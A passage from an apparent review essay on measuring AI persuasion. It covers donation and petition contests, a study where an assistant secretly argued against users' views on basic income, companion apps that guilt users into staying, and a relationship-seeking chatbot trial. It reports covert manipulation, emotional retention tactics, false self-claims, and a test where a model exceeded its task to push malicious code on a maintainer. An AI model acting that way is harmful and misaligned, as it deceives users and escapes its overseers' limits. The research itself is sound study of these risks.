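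"More than three times as effective" is the ratio of those two increases (21.3 ÷ 6.6 = 3.2), not of the total amounts raised. The ratio is imprecise because its denominator is small. The 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so if AI's effect is held at 21.3 pence, the ratio ranges from about 14 down to 1.8. The difference of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

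The sums were also tiny, whereas the firm raised about £36.50 per donor in its real campaigns for Save the Children (£824,297 from 22,583 donors). Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

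The donation experiment had no restricted AI, so it does not show whether volume explains the AI's advantage there. The petition experiments give a reason to doubt that it does, because supplying information was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. In the donation experiment, the researchers told the AI to explain what a gift would achieve, which had worked well in their earlier research on actions, but let the canvassers use their own methods. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of strategy.

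The text format probably helped the AI in all four experiments. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. In ordinary online chat, a fundraiser who can paste in prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap. In speech, neither side could deliver 300 words in under a second, and a canvasser's voice and manner may count for more. The participants were also strangers to their human partners, so the results do not show that AI would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

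The contest and the meta-analysis conflict less than they seem to. The meta-analysis covers studies up to May 2025, and seven of its twelve estimates come from single messages, where an AI model's speed gives it no advantage. The contest used newer models in long conversations. Its results suggest that AI has overtaken people in text chat, but an unknown part of the shift is due to the change of format.

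### Why model rankings are unstable

Chen, Kalla and Le rank Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle and Grok last. They describe this order as stable, and averaged over all the instructions it was similar in both of their experiments. But it changes when the two kinds of instruction are separated. Some of the chatbots received a plain request to persuade, and others received the same instruction to supply information that had worked best in the British experiments. In November 2025 their effects, in percentage points, were:

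| Model | Plain request | Instruction to supply information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 fell from first place to last. GPT-4.1 had also become less persuasive with this instruction in August, dropping from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the result is probably not due to chance. Differences of 2 or 3 points between the other models are well within the margin of error.

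These results also limit how much the information account can explain. When another language model scored the conversations for ten persuasive strategies, the use of sources and numbers was not associated with how far people's opinions moved. Suggesting concrete actions, such as contacting a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given the plain request. These are correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action to someone it has already persuaded. The measure also differs from the British one, which counted claims instead of rating how prominent the evidence was. Still, a method that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so, so a trend measured with a single set of instructions may partly reflect how well those instructions suit each new model.

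### How developers use these measurements

AI companies run similar tests to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, listed persuasion among the risks to track. In one of the company's tests, models wrote arguments like those on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and human raters compared them with real users' posts. Linch reports that GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, the accounts changed minds often enough to rank at about the 98th percentile. The two figures measure different things, and the secret accounts lied about who they were, but the gap suggests that ratings of written arguments can understate how persuasive a model is in a live exchange.

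In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for models and users, including restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

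The manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card and the accompanying safety report come from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. A developer has to extrapolate far from these results to apply such a threshold, because the experiments measured small shifts over one conversation, with at most a few dollars at stake, while the threshold describes severe harm across a society. The developer has to decide in advance how large an experimental effect would be worrying.

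A developer can better judge whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor by comparing the two directly than by testing each against static cards. The comparison should use several sets of instructions. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, it should also test a version trained to persuade, because outsiders can add that training. Testing only the unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model would have shown an effect of about 6 points and missed the 3 points that the researchers added through such training.

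## Measuring influence over weeks of ordinary use

In most of the experiments described so far, people talked to a persuasive chatbot because researchers paid them to. In ordinary use, people open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal, and an attempt to influence them has to wait for a suitable moment. Its average effect over weeks or months depends on three quantities:

Average influence = share of users it reaches × change among those users × share of the change that lasts

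Suppose a publisher's chatbot raises the share of people who choose a sponsored novel by 20 percentage points when they ask it about books. If one user in ten asks about books in a given month, the average effect across all users is 2 points. If half of that effect wears off before people buy anything, 1 point remains. A typical laboratory experiment exposes every participant and measures the result within minutes, so it estimates only the 20-point effect.

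### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

Velez and colleagues came closest to measuring the whole product. They built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran it on two commercial-grade language models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The people who signed up spent the first four weeks getting used to the assistant, and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. They could also import their preferences from a chatbot they already used.

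The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people who had stayed active into three groups. In the first group, of 1,422 people, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the ordinary assistant. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

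The instruction allowed the assistant to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or automation. If a second model flagged a mention at the end of a reply as forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have fixed views on it and because the assistant could raise it naturally in response to everyday questions about work and money.

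After eight weeks, everyone answered three questions about basic income. The group of 632 then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the questions again.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. Hidden persuasion shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect of the hidden persuasion and no sign that one was building up.

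The open conversation was therefore about ten times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise. It would be about five if the true hidden effect were at the top of its interval. The direct comparison between the two groups after the final chat is more precise, with a difference of 0.31 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.37).

The hidden effect was 0.05 points on the five-point scale, the same as the average effect of a single presidential campaign ad in the 2016 experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck. It was smaller than the shift of 0.12 standard deviations among people who switched on X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks. The hidden effect and the feed effect are both intention-to-treat effects over a similar period, though the feed could influence users on every visit and on many political issues at once.

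### Reach, fading and strength

After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had encountered the topic of basic income, though Velez and colleagues had expected almost everyone to. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested economic questions on the home page, and the share rose to 60%. Over the whole period, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, or roughly twice per person.

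The effect might have been small simply because so many people never received the argument. To check this, the researchers counted the people with whom the assistant had argued its assigned side at least once. The hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody except through those conversations, the average effect on the people it reached was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

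That is twice the uncorrected figure but only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rarity alone does not explain the gap.

Fading may explain some of the rest. People who had the open conversation answered the questions immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. Applying the same correction to them gives an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. The tenfold gap can then be split roughly into three parts:

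| Reason for the gap | Effects compared (SD) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Many people never received the argument | 0.068 and 0.034 | 2.0 |
| Time had passed since they received it | 0.14 and 0.068 | 2.1 |
| A passing mention is weaker than an open argument | 0.36 and 0.14 | 2.6 |

The last two ratios are much less reliable than the first. People with a recent opening may differ from other users, for instance by using the assistant more or caring more about the economy, and the 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.1.

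A smaller experiment also indicates how quickly such effects fade. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which was instructed to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, about 16% a week, almost nothing would be left after five months. But in the contest with expert persuaders, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, so fading probably slows down. Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the hidden effect was so small. Their study therefore does not show how long the effects of either the hidden or the open persuasion about basic income lasted.

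It is easier to show that the mentions were weak. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. The models were capable of more influence: in a separate test, a single open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

More mentions did not seem to shift attitudes further. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the assistant would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but attitudes in both groups shifted by about the same amount. The groups differed by only about one conversation in eight weeks, so this result does not show what a daily mention would do.

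### The cost of hiding the aim

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. By that definition, the secret instruction is clearly manipulation, and the open conversation is ordinary persuasion. Most experiments on AI cannot separate the two as clearly. In this experiment, the hidden version was far weaker, partly because the assistant had to keep its attempts brief and infrequent to hide them.

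Some users became suspicious even though the instruction was hidden. Compared with the control group, people in the hidden-instruction group were more likely to find the assistant biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and to feel it was trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 for each). These differences are small, and the researchers regard them as exploratory. The open chat had a much larger effect, increasing the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade users by 1.55 standard deviations.

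Participants' behaviour gave less clear evidence than their statements did. Those with the hidden instruction trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did and sent about four fewer messages each, a difference well within the margin of error. But all participants were paid to have ten conversations a week, which gave dissatisfied users a reason to stay. The experiment therefore cannot show how many would have stopped using the assistant if they had not been paid.

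A company that wanted a larger effect could instruct its chatbot to raise the subject more often or argue harder, but users would notice the attempt more easily and might find the product less pleasant. Velez and colleagues used an automated model of users' preferences to compare replies with hidden persuasion to openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the hidden ones scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on users' approval may therefore discourage open persuasion without discouraging hidden persuasion.

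Velez and colleagues list limitations that could bias the results in either direction. Several features of the study probably made persuasion easier than usual: politicians from both parties have endorsed ideas similar to basic income, payments encouraged people to use the assistant, and changes to the home page encouraged them to discuss economics. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue or during a prominent election.

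Other features of the study may have led it to underestimate what a determined company could achieve. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and did not train it to persuade or feed it biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the experiment began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers also say that even a very small shift could matter in a close election.

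### How often people raise politics

Velez and colleagues had to create openings, but a chatbot can also wait for users to bring up a subject themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September:

| Type of conversation | Share | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 14,400 |
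| Elections or voting | 0.51% | about 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | about 25 |
| Breaking the company's election rules | 0.002% | about 5 |

Few conversations with the assistant that Velez and colleagues built were about contentious subjects. The midterms accounted for 0.74% of conversations, the war in Iran for 0.7%, immigration for 0.3% and abortion for 0.04%.

These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever raise a subject can be much larger. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If each had an independent 0.51% chance of being about elections, the chance of at least one election conversation would be 1 − 0.9949^80, or 34%. The real figure is probably lower, because a few politically engaged people probably account for many of these conversations. To estimate reach, a researcher needs to count the different users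 who raise a subject.

The rates also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September rate. An average taken in a quiet week would miss the days closest to a vote, when influence on it has the least time to fade.

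Most users asked for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, rather than a recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's usage data, reports the same pattern. A chatbot can also slant an answer to a factual question through the facts it selects, so its possible influence is not limited to the 0.01% who asked how to vote. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests, including judicial races and ballot measures. Zaller's model of opinion predicts that one new argument has the most effect in these contests, because voters have heard few others.

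### The dispute over missing real-world effects

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in June, reports that AI beat expert persuaders, including professional campaigners, in a contest. Three essays from that autumn accept this result but disagree with the inference that AI is therefore changing many people's minds. They argue that there is little sign of this outside the laboratory.

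Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Experimenters pay for that attention, while a campaign has to compete for it. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and capturing attention, and places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments alone suggest because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact. Linch also acknowledges that experiments may not bring out everything a model can do, partly for ethical reasons.

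Tadepalli (2026) makes the most detailed case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, which examines elections and social media for effects. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that but did badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had caused a late swing that the polls missed, it should have favoured the Republicans.

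This is weak evidence about conversational AI, because a video made with AI is still an ad. Ads and other campaign contact had small effects long before AI could make ads. There was also no control group, so the result cannot show how Republicans would have done without the spending. A polling error of four points is several times larger than any effect the ads are likely to have had, so it could hide either a benefit or a backlash.

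Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters provide a closer test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters targeted. Chen and colleagues found a similar response on Meta, where 0.9% of the people who saw an invitation had a proper exchange with the bot.

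Even if every voter who replied had moved by 10 percentage points, the average effect on everyone the campaign texted would have been 0.17 points. The approximation used earlier for sample sizes gives the number of people needed to detect such an effect on a vote that is evenly split:

16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0017² ≈ 1.4 million people per group

Campaigns and pollsters would not notice an effect of this size in their results. The lack of observed effects is therefore good evidence against a very large influence on elections, but it provides little evidence about whether chatbots have the small average effects that low response rates would produce.

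Foreign influence operations have the same difficulty reaching people. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads among real audiences. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. These campaigns failed because they reached too few people for the quality of their arguments to matter.

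The eight-week experiment, published after all three essays, supports Simon's point about attention and adds to it. It was hard to get an argument in front of a user, and the argument had little effect when the user came across it in passing.

### Where openings are more common

Politics may be an unusually bad place to look for AI's influence, and Tadepalli explicitly limits the claim to politics and social media. A shopper who asks a chatbot for a novel has already raised the subject, expects a recommendation and may buy something within minutes. The chatbot does not have to steer the conversation towards books, and the effect has little time to fade. The book experiment, which found a very large effect on what people chose, may therefore be closer to ordinary use than a political debate is.

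People who ask for advice about money, work or health also give AI systems chances to influence them. On Velez and colleagues' platform, everyday money and work topics came up in 4.5% of conversations, six times as often as the midterms. The researchers' changes to the home page may have inflated that figure, but users still discussed their own finances far more often than an election.

The reply is also incomplete. The book experiment recruited people to choose a book, so it measured the effect of a sales conversation, not how often people have one. Nobody can estimate the overall effect until a company or researcher publishes both figures for the same product. Shoppers might also check more when they are spending their own money, or stop using an assistant whose recommendations disappoint them.

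Some attempts at influence would not appear in polls or sales figures. The AI Security Institute lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. In one of the institute's own tests, a model went outside its task and tried to persuade the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. In cases like these, an attacker may need to influence only one person, so an average over millions of users is the wrong measure. The institute cautions that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is.

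### Keeping people in the conversation

A company that depends on subscriptions or advertising may most want to influence people's use of its product. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have a chance to do so whenever a user says they are leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined what happens next in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025).

An analysis of 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps found that the chatbot used an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure in roughly four cases out of ten. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some ignored the goodbye. In role-play, a character might pretend to physically hold the user back.

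The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. People engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much after a manipulative reply as after an ordinary farewell. The ratio is large partly because people have little reason to continue after an ordinary farewell. If they sent a hypothetical average of 0.2 further messages in that case, 14 times as many would be 2.8. Some of the extra messages may also have been polite or irritated replies from people still trying to leave.

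Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. The tactics also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app. Measuring only session length would capture the gain in engagement but miss any later loss of customers. Guilt-tripping fits Noggle's account of manipulation, which includes pressure, more easily than an account based on hidden influence, because the user can see it happening.

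### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Attachment to a chatbot may take weeks to develop, whereas the effect of a goodbye message lasts minutes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether people could come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, as also happens in addiction.

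The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that made its replies friendlier and more personal. Adding this pattern produced a "relationship-seeking" chatbot, which joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers created five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts, much as a drug trial tests several doses. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional subjects or British politics.

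At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, the sadness participants reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average. It rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants' sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

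The relationship-seeking versions also raised people's stated intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. A single conversation had no such effect in a separate group of 1,506 people, so a one-session experiment would have missed it. A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

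To check the questionnaires against behaviour, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. They describe people as twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single conversation, but they base this on an odds ratio of 2.02. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that odds ratio implies about 28% did after a single conversation, making goodbyes about 1.6 times as likely. The researchers also did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Within the four-week study, the relationship-seeking versions as a whole did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, so the behavioural evidence for attachment is weaker than the questionnaire evidence.

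The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. In the most worrying category, which included 23% of people, wanting rose and liking fell. That percentage means little by itself, because each of the four categories would include about a quarter of people if both changes were random and unrelated. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more useful. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the worrying pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When people also discussed emotional subjects, there was one additional case for every 11 people.

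Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked with a moderately friendly chatbot rather than the friendliest one. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less friendly than that, but the researchers tested 100 models and found that friendliness had been increasing. Emotional conversations are much more common than requests for voting advice. Before the experiment, 8% of participants used AI weekly for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and another 4% did so daily.

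Users can become attached without being manipulated, since warmth and an interest in someone's day need not bypass their reasoning. But a language model's claims about its own life experiences are false, and the experiment varied these claims together with jokes and friendly questions, so it cannot show how much of the attachment depended on deception. A further trial could keep the friendly tone constant and randomly remove the false claims.

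### Attachment compared with time spent

Feed experiments usually record minutes of use, while the chatbot studies measure something closer to the reasons for continuing:

| Outcome | Study | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a platform | 2020 election studies of Facebook and Instagram | Whether people wanted to spend the time |
| Use beyond what people would choose in advance | Allcott and colleagues | Which features of the apps caused it |
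| Engagement after saying goodbye | De Freitas and colleagues | Whether people return the next day |
| Sadness at parting and the wish for future companionship | Kirk and colleagues | How much people would use the chatbot without a schedule |

Staying in a chat after saying goodbye is a better sign of unwanted use than total time, because the person has said they intend to stop. This behaviour resembles the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues found with social media, though it lasts only a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues studied a longer period but fixed the number of conversations, so greater attachment could not lead to much greater use. Their results therefore do not show that friendly chatbots take up more of people's time than feeds do.

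Time spent is also harder to interpret for a general-purpose chatbot than for a feed. An extra hour might mean that someone is lonely and cannot stop talking to the chatbot, or that they are using it to finish a tax return. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating Allcott and colleagues' tests of habit and self-control with chatbot users, measuring work and companionship separately. If people chose to limit their personal conversations but not their work use, that would be evidence of unwanted use that total minutes would not show.
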